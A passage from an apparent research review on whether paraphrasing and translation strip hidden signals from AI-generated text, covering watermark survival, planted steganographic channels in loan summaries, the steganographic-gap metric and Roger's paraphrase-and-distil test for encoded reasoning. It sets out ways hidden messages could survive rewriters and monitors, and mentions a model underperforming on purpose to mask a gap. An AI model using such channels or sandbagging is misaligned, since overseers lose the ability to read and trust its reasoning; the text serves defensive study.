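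Gisler and colleagues controlled the content much more tightly, but in their experiment the biased model did the paraphrasing. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write 1,000 sentences on subjects unrelated to animals, such as how microscopes work. They then told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, that it loved a particular animal and had it paraphrase the sentences. A second model scored each paraphrase for accuracy, and they kept only those that scored above 0.95 out of 1 and contained no words related to the animal. Finally, they trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the paraphrases and asked it 50 questions about its favourite animal, 200 times each.

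Student models trained on a dolphin-loving model's paraphrases named the dolphin 19.1 percentage points more often than students trained on a neutral model's paraphrases. The difference was 11.1 points for eagles, 2.6 for elephants, 2.1 for wolves and 3.6 for owls, though the owl result was not statistically significant. Even when the dolphin-loving model paraphrased insults about dolphins, its students named the dolphin 18.1 points more often. The neutral model's paraphrases of the same insults had no significant effect, so merely reading about dolphins wasn't the cause.

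A second check rejected only about 2% of the accepted paraphrases of the unrelated sentences, but no human reviewed them, so small differences in meaning may remain. The researchers also tested only one model, which they used as both paraphraser and student. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reproduces the effect with a different model, Llama 3.1 8B, and a preference for tigers, using paraphrases of a large collection of instructions and answers.

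These results show that a rewriter can introduce its own traits while barely changing the text's meaning, though they don't show that a neutral rewriter would fail to remove a teacher's trait. A developer who rewrites a training set therefore has to examine the rewriter as carefully as the teacher, especially if the rewriter shares a base model with the student. Gisler and colleagues suggest recording which model produced each piece of data and testing that model directly for unwanted traits.

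Other defences leave the text alone and constrain how the student learns from it. Liu and colleagues limit how far the student can move in the direction associated with a particular trait, which lowered the transfer of malicious responses from 29.55% to 6.45% with little effect on performance in the main task. Their method requires the developer to know which trait to guard against, but the one Yanagisawa and colleagues propose does not. It penalises any departure from the student's original word probabilities, strongly at first and then gradually less. In the GSM8K experiments, this reduced the average rise in naming the animal from 3.3 to 0.9 percentage points, and it suppressed the trait more consistently than paraphrasing the questions did. The students' average improvement at mathematics fell only slightly, from 23.0 to 22.2 points, although one of the five models, Llama 3 8B, lost 7.3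 points of its improvement.

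## How much of a weak signal survives paraphrase and translation: evidence from watermarks

People disagree about how completely rewriting erases a faint pattern spread over many words. The best measurements come from studies of watermarks.

### A secret split of the vocabulary

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) introduced KGW, the most studied watermarking scheme. Before the model writes each token, a program uses a secret key and the preceding token or tokens to divide the vocabulary randomly into a green list and a red list. It then makes the model somewhat more likely to choose green tokens. The lists change at each position, so no word is always green and the text looks ordinary to readers.

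In a common setting, a quarter of the vocabulary is green and the program multiplies the odds of a green token by about 7.4. This raises the green share from 25% to about 71% when many next tokens are equally likely. Predictable text carries less of the watermark because, when only one word makes sense, the model writes it whether or not it is green.

Anyone with the key can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens without running the model. If a text has T tokens, G of them green, and the green list makes up a fraction γ of the vocabulary, the text's score is

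z = (G − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

The numerator is the number of green tokens above what chance would give, and the denominator is how much that number typically varies by chance. With a threshold of 4, the detector wrongly flags about 3 unmarked texts in 100,000.

### The effect of length

Suppose a watermarked text has 200 tokens and half of them are green. We would expect 50 green tokens by chance and the text has 100, so it scores 50/√37.5 = 8.2. A rewriter then replaces most of the wording, and the green share falls to 30%. The rewritten text has 60 green tokens and scores 1.6, which is too low for it to be identified as watermarked.

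A text six times as long, rewritten in the same way, has 360 green tokens out of 1,200, where chance would give 300. Its score is 60/15 = 4, which equals the threshold. The surplus is six times as large, but chance variation is only √6 times as large, because random deviations partly cancel out. The score therefore grows with the square root of the length, so a small surviving bias can become detectable in a long enough text.

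Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, rearrange the formula to give the length at which an average text reaches a score of z:

T = z²(1 − γ) / (γε²)

Here ε is the proportional surplus of green tokens. It is 0.2 in the example because 30% is a fifth more than 25%. Since ε is squared, removing four fifths of the bias raises the required length 25-fold, from 48 tokens to 1,200. If the rewriter left a surplus of one percentage point instead of five, the detector would need 30,000 tokens.

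### Which words carry the remaining signal

A token's colour depends on the tokens before it, so a word that the rewriter keeps can still stop contributing to the signal if the words before it change. If the colour depends on *h* preceding tokens, all *h* + 1 tokens have to survive, and the expected share of the signal that remains is the share of kept tokens raised to the power *h* + 1. *Linguistic Holonomy and Statistical Watermarks* (2026) reports a test of this on artificial sequences of 400 tokens. With half the tokens kept at random, the measured shares of the signal were 0.50, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.065 for *h* from 0 to 3, almost exactly as predicted.

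Real edits don't fall at random, and their placement affects how many pairs of neighbouring words survive. Replacing the second half of a text keeps nearly half of the pairs intact, while replacing every other word changes the same number of words but keeps none. *Linguistic Holonomy and Statistical Watermarks* likewise found that, for a fixed share of kept tokens, the remaining signal depended only on where the edits fell.

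Translation seems to leave some stretches of text intact. *ChainMark* (2026) tested a watermark based on pairs of neighbouring tokens by translating 300 outputs of 200 tokens each into French, German, Russian and Chinese and back. The share of the watermark score that survived was at or above the square of the share of unedited tokens, which is the level expected if edits fell independently. In a looser version of the watermark, about a quarter of the score survived a round trip through Chinese.

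### Paraphrase

Kirchenbauer and colleagues generated watermarked text with a small Llama model, then paraphrased it with GPT-3.5 and Dipper, a model built for paraphrasing. They report the AUC, the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen watermarked text higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

The AUC for detecting the watermark was above 0.999 before paraphrasing. Paraphrasing lowered it by 0.05 to 0.15 for texts of about 200 tokens. It stayed above 0.9 for texts that started at 600 tokens, even though GPT-3.5 shortened them to about 300. According to Kirchenbauer and colleagues, paraphrases tend to repeat long words and phrases from the original, which still contain some of the watermark.

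Human writers removed more of the signal than the models did. Fourteen experienced writers rewrote watermarked passages to remove the watermark while trying to keep the length and meaning. The detector still recognised their text after an average of about 800 tokens, at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000.

In *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) introduced the paraphraser Dipper and varied how heavily it rewrote 300-token texts from two older models. They set the detector to flag 1% of human-written texts. The last column gives an automatic score, out of 100, for how well the GPT2-XL paraphrases kept the original meaning.

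| Rewriting | Watermark detected, GPT2-XL | Watermark detected, OPT-13B | Similarity of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 99.9% | – |
| About 20% of wording changed | 97.1% | 96.2% | 99.2 |
| About 40% | 85.8% | 84.8% | 98.4 |
| About 60% | 68.9% | 63.7% | 96.9 |
| About 60%, with reordering | 57.2% | 52.8% | 94.3 |

Even the heaviest rewriting left the watermark detectable in more than half of the texts. The paraphrasers were from 2023, and a current model might leave it detectable in fewer.

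The content survived paraphrase better than the watermark did. Krishna and colleagues also searched a database of 15 million stored outputs for texts that matched the paraphrases in meaning. At the same false-alarm rate, this search detected 97% of paraphrases in one collection and 80% in another.

How much of the signal seems to survive also depends on the detector. The KGW detector counts green tokens over the whole text, which isn't always the best use of the evidence. *On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark Detection* (2025) reports that tests of the whole distribution of token scores, not just their total, still detected watermarks well after word deletion and synonym substitution in texts of 250 to 300 tokens. *Signature filtering* (2026) describes another addition to the detector, which detected some watermarks in edited text more often than an earlier improvement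 did.

### Translation into another language

Early results on translation looked much worse for the watermark. In *Can Watermarks Survive Translation?*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2024) had two 7-billion-parameter models answer 500 English prompts with 200-token texts, watermarked with KGW or one of two other methods. They used GPT-3.5 to translate the answers into Chinese, Japanese, French and German, then ran the watermark detector on the translations.

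On average, the scores changed by 84% to 98% of their original size, depending on the watermark and the model. The correlation between a text's scores before and after translation averaged only 0.05 to 0.28, so a strongly marked text was barely more likely than a weakly marked one to have a high score afterwards. The scores survived no better with French and German than with Chinese and Japanese, although French and German are much closer to English.

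But the detector scored the Chinese words by the colours the key assigned to them, which are unrelated to the colours of the original English words. The test would show an almost total loss even if a reader could work out every original English word from the translation.

He and colleagues also modified the watermark. Their version, X-SIR, uses a bilingual dictionary to put words with the same meaning on the same list, so that a green English word translates to a green Chinese word. In tests with Chinese and Japanese, this raised the AUC by an average of 0.22 over the watermark it was built on. The benefit was smaller for French and German, which the model's vocabulary covered less well. X-SIR also did slightly better under paraphrase, which they describe as a kind of translation within one language.

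### Translating the text back

Mohamed and Gubri (2025), in *Is Multilingual LLM Watermarking Truly Multilingual?*, show that some of the ordinary KGW signal survives translation. They generated watermarked English text with Aya-23 8B, a multilingual model, and translated it into 17 languages. When they ran the detector directly on the translations, the AUC ranged from 0.575 for Tamil to 0.767 for Dutch.

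The STEAM method translates the suspect text into up to 20 languages from a list of 133, scores each version and keeps the highest score, so it can be used when the original language is unknown. This raised the AUC to between 0.967 and 0.982. With the detector set to flag 1% of unmarked texts, STEAM caught 58% of the French translations, up from 22%, and 50% of the Tamil ones, up from 8%.

Keeping the highest of 20 scores could favour certain languages whether or not a text has a watermark. In one set of Tamil texts, a single token made up 21.5% of all tokens, so the score depended heavily on whether that token was green. Mohamed and Gubri corrected for this by measuring the usual share of green tokens in 500 human-written texts for each language.

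A translator that doesn't know the secret key can't put a watermark back into a text. By the data-processing inequality, any signal detected after back-translation must already have been present in the translated text. So although the first translation erased some of the signal, it preserved some in another form by replacing English words with foreign ones that usually translate back to them.

STEAM's recovery of the signal doesn't depend on using the same translator in both directions. Mohamed and Gubri tried all nine combinations of three translation systems, and the AUC was above 0.94 in each. A second translation, into German, Korean or Bengali, removed more of the signal and lowered the average AUC to 0.884. They designed STEAM for translation, not for paraphrase, which there is no obvious way to reverse.

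With English removed from the list of candidate languages, STEAM's average AUC was still 0.967, although the stricter measure fell, for instance from 61% to 36% for Dutch. The researchers attribute the high AUC to related languages on the list. But a related language should restore only some of the English wording, so part of STEAM's advantage may have another cause.

STEAM also detected longer texts less often, although the square-root rule predicts the opposite. Averaged over the 17 languages, it caught about 80% of the shortest third of the texts and 33% of the longest third, at the same 1% false-alarm rate. Long and short texts may have differed in other ways, since nobody assigned the lengths at random. The rule also assumes that unmarked text deviates from the expected green share only by chance. If an unmarked text keeps repeating a phrase that happens to be green, its score grows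 with length too. That could cancel the advantage of length, but it doesn't obviously explain why detection was worse for long texts.

### Round trips and summaries

In *BanglaLorica*, Tariqul, Milkan and colleagues (2026) had a Bangla version of Llama 3 answer 500 prompts, then translated the answers into English and back. The detection rate fell from 88.5% to 9% for KGW, and from 91.2% to 13% for a second watermark. It stayed below 20% whether the texts had 100, 150 or 200 tokens. These results seem to conflict with the idea that translating back recovers the signal.

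Much of the difference from STEAM may come from the threshold. Tariqul and colleagues required a KGW score of 4, which almost no unmarked text reaches. If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, STEAM's AUC of 0.976 for French means that watermarked texts score 2.8 higher on average than unmarked ones. About 68% of them would pass a threshold set to flag 1% of unmarked texts, but only 12% would pass a threshold of 4. The real scores won't follow this pattern exactly, and the languages and translators also differed. Still, a detection rate of 9% at a strict threshold is compatible with a good deal of the signal surviving.

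Tariqul and colleagues also conclude that longer texts alone don't restore detection. They tested too narrow a range of lengths to settle this, because going from 100 to 200 tokens raises the expected score by only 41%.

Translating and summarising a text removes more of a watermark than translating it alone. Ganesan (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Summarization as a Black-Box Watermark Removal Attack*, tested four watermarks in five languages, with summaries 15% to 25% as long as the originals. For X-SIR, the detection AUC was 0.83 after paraphrase and 0.82 after translation, but 0.53 after translation and summarisation, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Most of the other results Ganesan reports were also close to guessing.

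The shorter length accounts for part of this loss. Cutting a text to a fifth of its length divides its score by √5 even if the green share doesn't change, which would lower the score of 8.2 in the earlier example to 3.7. Ganesan assessed the quality of the summaries mainly by their length and by reading them, so it's unclear how much useful content disappeared along with the watermark. One AUC, for a watermark in Hindi, was 0.42, which is far enough below the 0.5 expected from guessing to suggest that something other than the watermark was also affecting the scores.

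### From watermarks to hidden messages

A KGW watermark conveys about one bit: either the text has the mark or it doesn't. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) calls the scheme "zero-bit", since it carries no message beyond its own presence. A hidden calculation needs far more capacity than that. If a fraction *p* of the tokens is green, the average evidence per token, in bits, is

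p log₂(p/γ) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − γ))

In the earlier example, rewriting reduces the watermark's information from 0.21 to 0.009 bits per token, a loss of about 96%, but the watermark is still detectable in a text of moderate length. At four characters per token, the remaining information is about 2.3 bits per kilobyte. This is close to the limit of 3 that Roger and Greenblatt measured, but only by coincidence, because the example's 30% green share is invented. The calculation still shows that the low capacity they measured is compatible with watermarks that survive paraphrase.

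Whether a signal this faint matters depends on how long the receiver can wait. A model that hides an intermediate step usually needs it within the next few passages, so it can't collect evidence over 1,200 tokens for each bit. Copies of a model that are waiting for a signal to act could collect evidence over many answers, so the watermark results are more worrying in that case.

A watermark also has to work on any text the model produces. The watermarking program applies the same rule at every position and does not control what the text is about. A model hiding a message could wait for a request that leaves it many free choices, or it could put the message in the content, which the database search by Krishna and colleagues recognised even after paraphrasing. Such a message might survive much better than a watermark.

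KGW's designers also didn't adapt it to any particular rewriter. More of a watermark survives when researchers do adapt it, as with X-SIR. In another example, Tariqul and colleagues added a second watermark after the text was written, which raised detection after the round trip to between 40% and 50%, though the meaning drifted somewhat. A model trained against a fixed rewriter could make similar gains, but it would have to do so without the program that computes a watermark's secret list for every token.

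## Whether one rewrite can erase the signal and keep the content

Heavier rewriting removes more of a watermark but gives the rewriter more chances to change the text's meaning. A developer who relies on rewriting needs it to remove the signal without changing the content. Anwar and colleagues tested whether two paraphrasers could do both on summaries of loan applications, measuring how much of the signal they removed and how much they changed the content.

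### One hidden bit in a loan summary

The researchers adapted the earlier loan task, in which nationality determined the right decision and the finances predicted it only about 70% of the time. They chose six ways to convey nationality, two each in formatting, wording and content, rather than waiting for reinforcement learning to produce a slant.

For each channel, the researchers had Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, write summaries that followed a rule for encoding nationality. They discarded any that broke the rule or openly hinted at nationality. They then trained a copy of the model both to write such summaries and to make decisions from them. The training prompts left out the rule, so the copy had to learn it from examples. All six trained models made the right decision every time from summaries that had not been paraphrased.

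The untrained model then paraphrased 1,000 new summaries per channel under each of two prompts. The mild prompt, adapted from one Roger had written for mathematical reasoning, instructed the model to make phrasing and layout uniform but keep every detail. The aggressive prompt instructed it to assume that any feature of the text's form might hide information, and to choose its own words, sentence breaks and formatting while preserving every fact. To measure the damage, the researchers had the same model compare 100 paraphrases with their originals for each combination of channel and prompt.

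| Channel | Right decisions after mild paraphrase | Right decisions after aggressive paraphrase | Content damaged by mild | Content damaged by aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting A | 100% | 61% | 2% | 12% |
| Formatting B | 96% | 74% | 4% | 12% |
| Wording A | 84% | 38% | 5% | 24% |
| Wording B | 50% | 52% | 0% | 16% |
| Content A | 100% | 95% | 3% | 19% |
| Content B | 100% | 100% | 6% | 14% |

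The mild paraphraser reduced decisions to guesswork on only one channel, Wording B, and left the other five at 84% to 100%. The aggressive one disrupted all four formatting and wording channels but damaged 16% of the sampled summaries, against 3% for the mild one. Both left the content channels nearly intact, as expected, because a faithful paraphrase has to keep the content.

The formatting channels survived partly because the paraphraser didn't follow its instructions. Under the mild prompt, it was supposed to make the layout uniform, but in the printed examples it standardised one summary and left another unchanged. A short program could have standardised the layout every time without changing any figures, so formatting is a poor example of an unavoidable trade-off between removing the signal and damaging the content.

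Accuracy percentages also make a weak signal look stronger than it is. If mistakes are equally likely in both directions, a reader that is right 84% of the time gets about 0.37 bits per summary, and one that is right 61% of the time gets about 0.035 bits.

One bit was enough to decide the loan here, and a one-kilobyte summary could retain that bit while staying within the limit of 3 bits per kilobyte that Roger and Greenblatt measured.

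Anwar and colleagues point out that they planted these channels by training on clear examples. A code that emerged on its own during reinforcement learning might be noisier and easier to disrupt. They also tested only one invented domain. In their view, the results show that paraphrasing can fail, but not that it always will.

### What the paraphraser got wrong

One applicant had an annual income of $28,400 and annual expenses of $18,742. The aggressive paraphraser changed the expenses to $18,742 a month, or about $225,000 a year. Later in the same paraphrase, it correctly stated that the applicant earned $9,658 more than they spent, so a careful reader could have spotted the contradiction.

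Other errors made the text vaguer. A loan equal to 50.8% of the applicant's income became "roughly half", and 12 years of self-employment became "a decade and a half". In another summary, the paraphraser kept the statement that expenses exceeded income but dropped both amounts and the size of the loan.

The 16% figure is only approximate because the same model wrote the paraphrases and judged the damage, so it may have missed errors that it tends to make. It also counted some harmless changes as damage, as in one example where the aggressive paraphrase mainly wrote the dollar amounts out in words.

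More rewording didn't consistently mean more damage. The aggressive paraphraser replaced about 68% of the pairs of neighbouring words in the Content A summaries and damaged 19% of those summaries. In the Content B summaries, it replaced 83% of the pairs but damaged only 14% of the summaries. A more careful rewriter might therefore be able to change most of the wording with fewer errors, though neither prompt achieved this.

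To find out whether the errors affected decisions, Anwar and colleagues trained another copy of the model to decide from ordinary summaries. They then tested it on 2,000 summaries with no hidden signal, before and after paraphrasing. Aggressive paraphrasing lowered its overall accuracy only from 69% to 66%, but shifted its errors towards wrong approvals. The model approved 41% of the applicants it should have rejected, up from 33%, and 74% of those it should have accepted, up from 71%. Mild paraphrasing changed each of these rates by no more than about two percentage points.

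The researchers think the vaguer language hid high expenses and shortfalls, which are the usual reasons for rejection. That fits the examples, but the unfamiliar style might also have led to some of the extra approvals, even if the rewrites had kept every fact. In a separate test, the same model tended to accept applicants regardless of their finances when the summaries were written in a style it hadn't seen in training.

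### Measuring what only one reader can use

If decisions get worse after a rewrite, the rewriter may have removed the code, damaged the facts, or both. The steganographic gap helps separate these effects by comparing a reader who knows the code with an equally able monitor who doesn't. Write U for the best score that a reader can achieve on some task, R for the reader with the code and S for the monitor. The text is worth

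I_R = U_R(with the text) − U_R(without it)

to the reader with the code, and

I_S = U_S(with the text) − U_S(without it)

to the monitor. The steganographic gap is the difference:

Δ = I_R − I_S

Dividing Δ by I_R, the text's value to the reader with the code, gives the normalised gap, which is the share of that value the monitor can't use.

Suppose both readers are right half the time without the text. With it, the reader who knows the code is right 90% of the time and the monitor 60%. The text therefore raises the first reader's accuracy by 40 percentage points and the monitor's by 10, so the gap is 30 points and the normalised gap is 0.75. If a careless rewrite blurs some facts but keeps the code, both readers might do five points worse. Decoding accuracy would fall to 85%, which could be mistaken for partial removal of the code, but the gap would still be 30 points.

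If a rewrite removes the code and keeps the facts, both readers are right 60% of the time and the gap between them is zero. The gap is also zero if the rewrite ruins the whole text and both readers can only guess. A developer therefore also has to check the monitor's score to confirm that the useful content survived.

In the six-channel experiment, the monitor was the model trained on ordinary summaries. The table gives the gap in percentage points.

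| Channel | Original | After mild paraphrase | After aggressive paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting A | 52 | 51 | 13 |
| Formatting B | 34 | 29 | 8 |
| Wording A | 28 | 12 | −32 |
| Wording B | 27 | −23 | −21 |
| Content A | 48 | 47 | 42 |
| Content B | 28 | 29 | 30 |

After aggressive paraphrasing, the monitor's accuracy on Formatting B was 74%, but it was nearly as accurate from the finances alone. The gap between these two accuracies is therefore a better measure of how much of Formatting B survived than a comparison with the 50% expected from guessing. On the content channels the gap barely changed, which confirms that the signal was still there.

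However, this experiment wasn't a demanding test of the gap's main advantage. The monitor's accuracy on each channel varied by no more than 2.7 points across the original and paraphrased summaries, so almost all the change in the gap came from the reader with the code. Subtracting the monitor's score mostly gave a fairer baseline than chance accuracy.

A negative gap shows that the reader's old decoding rules no longer work, but some hidden information may remain. On Wording A, aggressive paraphrasing had partly swapped the signal's labels, so a reader that kept using its old rules did worse than one that had never learned them. The definition uses the best score each reader could achieve, whereas the researchers kept using a reader trained on the original summaries. A reader retrained on the paraphrases could have learned to reverse the labels, or gone back to judging the finances.

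### Choosing the monitor and the task

The accuracy gap between the reader with the code and the monitor is meaningful only if the two are about equally capable. On the original Formatting A summaries, the monitor was right only 48% of the time. When Anwar and colleagues had it rewrite each summary in its own style before deciding, its accuracy rose to 65%, so about a third of the original 52-point gap came from the monitor's trouble with the unfamiliar style. Rewriting didn't help with Content A, where the encoded summaries included misleading material that only the trained reader had learned to ignore.

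A weak monitor can also make the gap too small. In another experiment, a 14-billion-parameter model read its own reasoning on school mathematics problems, and a 3-billion-parameter monitor read a copy with some words enciphered. With no words enciphered, the gap was −19 points because the reasoning helped the monitor more, raising its score from 15% to 93% and the larger model's from 32% to 91%. The gap became positive only when about 30% of the words were enciphered. With a monitor of equal size, it was already slightly positive at 10%.

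A more capable model can be a worse monitor. Anwar and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to write enciphered reasoning about a deliberate flaw in a program, then asked several monitors to find the input that triggered the flaw. In one round, the gap was 9 points with ordinary GPT-4.1 as the monitor and 56 points with the newer GPT-5. GPT-5 often returned an empty answer when it saw the cipher, possibly because of its safety training. A developer who tested only with GPT-5 would have thought the reasoning was much harder to read than it was.

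How much content a rewrite appears to keep also depends on the task used to test it. When the researchers enciphered every word in a set of reasoning traces but left the numbers unchanged, a monitor could still use the numbers to choose the right answer, and the gap was only 2.5 points. But its accuracy at judging whether the reasoning mentioned being tested fell from 87% to about 50%, which is chance level. A developer who tested only for the right answer would have missed that the monitor could no longer read most of the text.

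The developer must also be able to replay the text to both readers and observe their choices without real consequences, which reasoning traces usually allow. The hidden information must also make a difference during the test. Suppose a hidden bit tells an agent whether to follow a future public announcement or do the opposite. The bit is useless until the announcement, so the gap is zero before then. Anwar and colleagues prove that the test can miss such information whenever it leaves out something the agent will later know.

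A model that recognised the test could also hide a gap by performing badly on purpose. The researchers argue that this would be difficult, because the model would have to match the monitor's score without knowing which monitor the developer used.

### Training a paraphraser to expose the code

A rewriter can close the gap by making the text less useful to the reader with the code or more useful to the monitor. Anwar and colleagues trained a paraphraser to do the second. They first taught a small model to track a coin through a series of flips while using private labels for its two sides. A 3-billion-parameter paraphraser then learned by reinforcement learning to restate this reasoning. Apart from a penalty for bad formatting, its reward was

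r = −[(e_R − d_R) − (e_S − d_S)] − max(0, b_R − e_R)

Each letter equals 1 if the answer it stands for is right and 0 if it is wrong. Each model gives answer *d* without any reasoning to read and answer *e* using the paraphrase, while *b*_R is the writing model's answer from its original reasoning. The bracket is the gap for a single problem, and the last term penalises paraphrases that spoil the writing model's answer.

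Suppose the writing model can solve a problem only with its reasoning, and the monitor can't solve it without help. If the paraphraser copies the private labels, the writing model succeeds and the monitor fails, so the reward is −1. If the paraphraser garbles the reasoning so that both models fail, the gap between them disappears, but the last term still makes the reward −1. To earn 0, the paraphraser has to let the monitor succeed, which it can do by translating the labels into plain language.

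Paraphrasing left the writing model's gain from the reasoning at 51 percentage points but raised the monitor's from about 4 to 48, reducing the normalised gap between them from 0.93 to 0.06. A paraphraser trained without the gap term left the normalised gap at 0.91, so practice at paraphrasing wasn't enough. In the printed examples, the successful paraphraser replaced the private labels with "heads" and "tails".

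This approach exposes the hidden content instead of erasing it, which is useful if a monitor can act on that content in time. The rewriter must be able to read the code. Roger and Greenblatt wanted a rewriter too weak to read it, because one that could might pass the message on.

The result is also narrow, because the researchers trained and tested the paraphraser on the same code. It may simply have learned by trial and error what these labels meant. It also lost some of the content. In the printed examples, it listed the side that came up after each flip but left out whether that side matched the previous one, which the original had recorded. The reward protected only the final answers. To train such a paraphraser for a real model, a developer would need tasks with known answers and a suspected code to practise on.

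Making the monitor reason for longer about each trace may sometimes be enough. When Anwar and colleagues tried this on a simpler version of the coin code, the gap shrank and the monitors more often worked out explicitly what the labels meant. This approach leaves the trace unchanged, so it can't damage the content.

### The cost when agents work together

Damage to the content matters more when other agents build on the rewritten text. *ChatDev* (2023) reports that agents in its software-building system often suggest improvements during their discussions, such as a graphical interface or a harder version of a game.

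The earlier figures for paraphrasing every message in this system covered only the four programs that the agents sometimes completed. The full trial in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* also included a poker game, which the agents never completed. They attempted each program ten times for each kind of message. The survey credits the work to a 2024 post by Schroeder de Witt, Motwani and colleagues.

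| Messages between agents | Full success | Partial success | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 15 | 19 | 16 |
| Paraphrased without context | 4 | 16 | 30 |
| Paraphrased with context | 3 | 14 | 33 |

If the 50 attempts in each row were independent, a fall from 15 successes to 4 would happen by chance only about 1% of the time. Results on the poker game also got worse, from seven partial successes and three failures without paraphrasing to ten failures with either paraphraser. The size of the effect is less certain, because seven of the 15 original successes came from one program, Painter, which succeeded once or not at all with paraphrasing.

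These results don't show which changes caused the failures. Software depends on exact names, so a paraphraser that renamed a file or a function in one message could break work that another agent had already done. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which simulates people using coding agents, guards against this by requiring its paraphraser to leave every figure, file name, command and error message unchanged, along with any negative words and the speaker's degree of certainty. These stricter rules might have prevented some of the failures in ChatDev. But a writer can choose many of the protected details, such as file names, and the paraphraser would have to copy any information hidden in them.

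The loss in ChatDev looks much larger than the 8% fall in quality that Roger and Greenblatt measured for single answers, though the two studies scored different things. One possible reason is that errors accumulate as agents build on each other's messages. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* describes a separate experiment in which GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles and answered ten factual questions about each version. Its share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite, an average loss of roughly 6% per rewrite. Some of the rewrites were meant to be funny or to suit teenagers, so a paraphraser told to keep every fact should do better. But even if it lost only 1% of the facts each time, it would lose about 8% over eight rewrites.

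## What it shows when a model reasons as well from paraphrased text

A developer can also use a rewriter to test whether a model's reasoning depends on its exact wording. If the model gets fewer answers right after its reasoning is reworded, the original wording may have carried information that it needed. If it does just as well, the wording may not have mattered. Anthropic has used a version of this test to look for encoded reasoning in some of its most capable models, but researchers disagree about how much an unchanged score proves.

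### Rewording the start of the reasoning

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, gave a 175-billion-parameter model multiple-choice questions from eight collections and had it reason step by step before answering. A language model then reworded the beginning of the reasoning, and the original model wrote the rest and answered. Accuracy stayed about the same, so they concluded that the benefit of the reasoning didn't depend on its particular phrasing. Replacing the reasoning with dots gave no improvement over answering directly, which suggests that the benefit didn't come from extra processing time either.

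Reasoning raised accuracy by 15 percentage points on one of the eight sets of questions, a collection of algebra problems, but by less than 5 on six others, and it lowered accuracy on the last. There was therefore little improvement for a hidden code to account for. The traces also averaged only four sentences. Since the model wrote the end of each trace itself, it could have put back a hidden step that the paraphrase had removed.

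Some of the paraphrases lost information. In a printed example, the original reasoning concludes that light and sound have only one thing in common, that both are waves, and then names choice C. The paraphrase leaves out the choice and ends by stressing how much light and sound differ.

### Training copies on original and paraphrased reasoning

In 2025, Roger published a different kind of test for Anthropic, the paraphrase-and-distil test. Distilling a model's reasoning means training another model to imitate it. Roger took 10,000 correct mathematics traces from an early checkpoint of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a version saved partway through training. He had an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, paraphrase them with instructions to standardise the format. Random sampling added some variation in the wording. Roger discarded the roughly 10% of traces whose length changed by more than a quarter.

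Roger then trained two copies of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's base model, which had not yet had reinforcement learning. One copy learned to imitate the original traces and the other the paraphrased ones, both with final answers included. In the test, each copy solved problems from MATH, a standard collection of competition problems, and wrote all its own reasoning, without a paraphraser.

If Claude 3.7 Sonnet had developed a code during reinforcement learning, the base model wouldn't have learned it yet. The copy trained on the original traces could learn the code by imitation. If the paraphraser had removed the code, and the code was important for getting the right answers, the copy trained on the paraphrased traces should do worse.

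Over 1,500 answers, the two copies were almost equally accurate, with a sampling error of about one percentage point for each. Roger concluded that encoded reasoning didn't play a significant role on MATH.

As baselines, Roger trained one copy to answer with no reasoning and another to count from 1 to 3,000 before answering. Both did poorly, so the problems required reasoning, and extra processing time was no substitute. Roger puts the gain from reasoning at more than 50 points, so a code could have accounted for a much larger gain here than on most of the 2023 questions.

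Roger repeated the comparison with four weaker base models. They scored much lower overall, but again it made little difference whether they learned from originals or paraphrases.

### Chunked paraphrases and missing words

In another version, the paraphraser restated each trace in separate chunks, which made the style less consistent. Copies trained on these paraphrases were slightly less accurate. Roger thought the difference was probably real, because all the copies answered the same questions and accuracy fell with several base models.

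A commenter explained that the chunked version might be the better test because paraphrasing the chunks separately is more likely to break a hidden pattern. A paraphraser that restates a whole trace at once may replace one code with another, for instance by turning every numbered list into a bulleted one, and the copy can then learn the new code.

The small loss could therefore mean that the chunked paraphrases had broken a code. But an inconsistent style may also be harder to imitate, and Roger didn't remove the chunked paraphrases whose length had changed a lot.

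Roger also deleted words at random from the traces before training one of the weaker base models on them. Deleting 5% of the words lowered accuracy slightly, and deleting 20% lowered it much more. Accuracy fell by about the same amount for original and paraphrased traces. If the originals had contained a fragile code that the paraphrases lacked, deletion should have lowered accuracy more for the originals. But Roger considers this evidence ambiguous, because base models struggle to imitate badly damaged text. A weak base model might also never have learned the code.

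The printed examples show that the paraphraser changed some content. In the original trace for one trigonometry problem, the model reaches the correct answer, −2, several times and keeps deciding to double-check it. The paraphrase twice follows the correct answer with "This is wrong." A chunked paraphrase of another trace contains "This doesn't help with X", apparently an unfilled template. Accuracy stayed nearly the same despite such errors, so nearly equal accuracy isn't evidence that a paraphraser has preserved everything.

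### Paraphrasing while the model reasons

A more direct test would paraphrase each passage before the model continues, as the defence does. Roger tried this briefly and found the results hard to interpret. Asking the model to divide its thoughts into marked blocks lowered its accuracy on MATH by 7 points, even without any paraphrasing.

Paraphrasing a trace block by block may also lead the model to copy the paraphraser's style. The paraphraser then restates text that already resembles its own, so distortions can build up over a long trace. Accuracy might fall because of these effects rather than because paraphrasing removed a hidden code.

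Roger suggested first training a copy on ordinary traces divided into blocks, to get it used to the blocks. Another option was to paraphrase a random number of blocks at the start of each training trace, which would also get the copy used to paraphrased text, but the copy might then learn a paraphrased version of the code. A commenter proposed running the paraphraser throughout the model's training, which would turn the test into the training method discussed earlier.

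### Use in Anthropic's system cards

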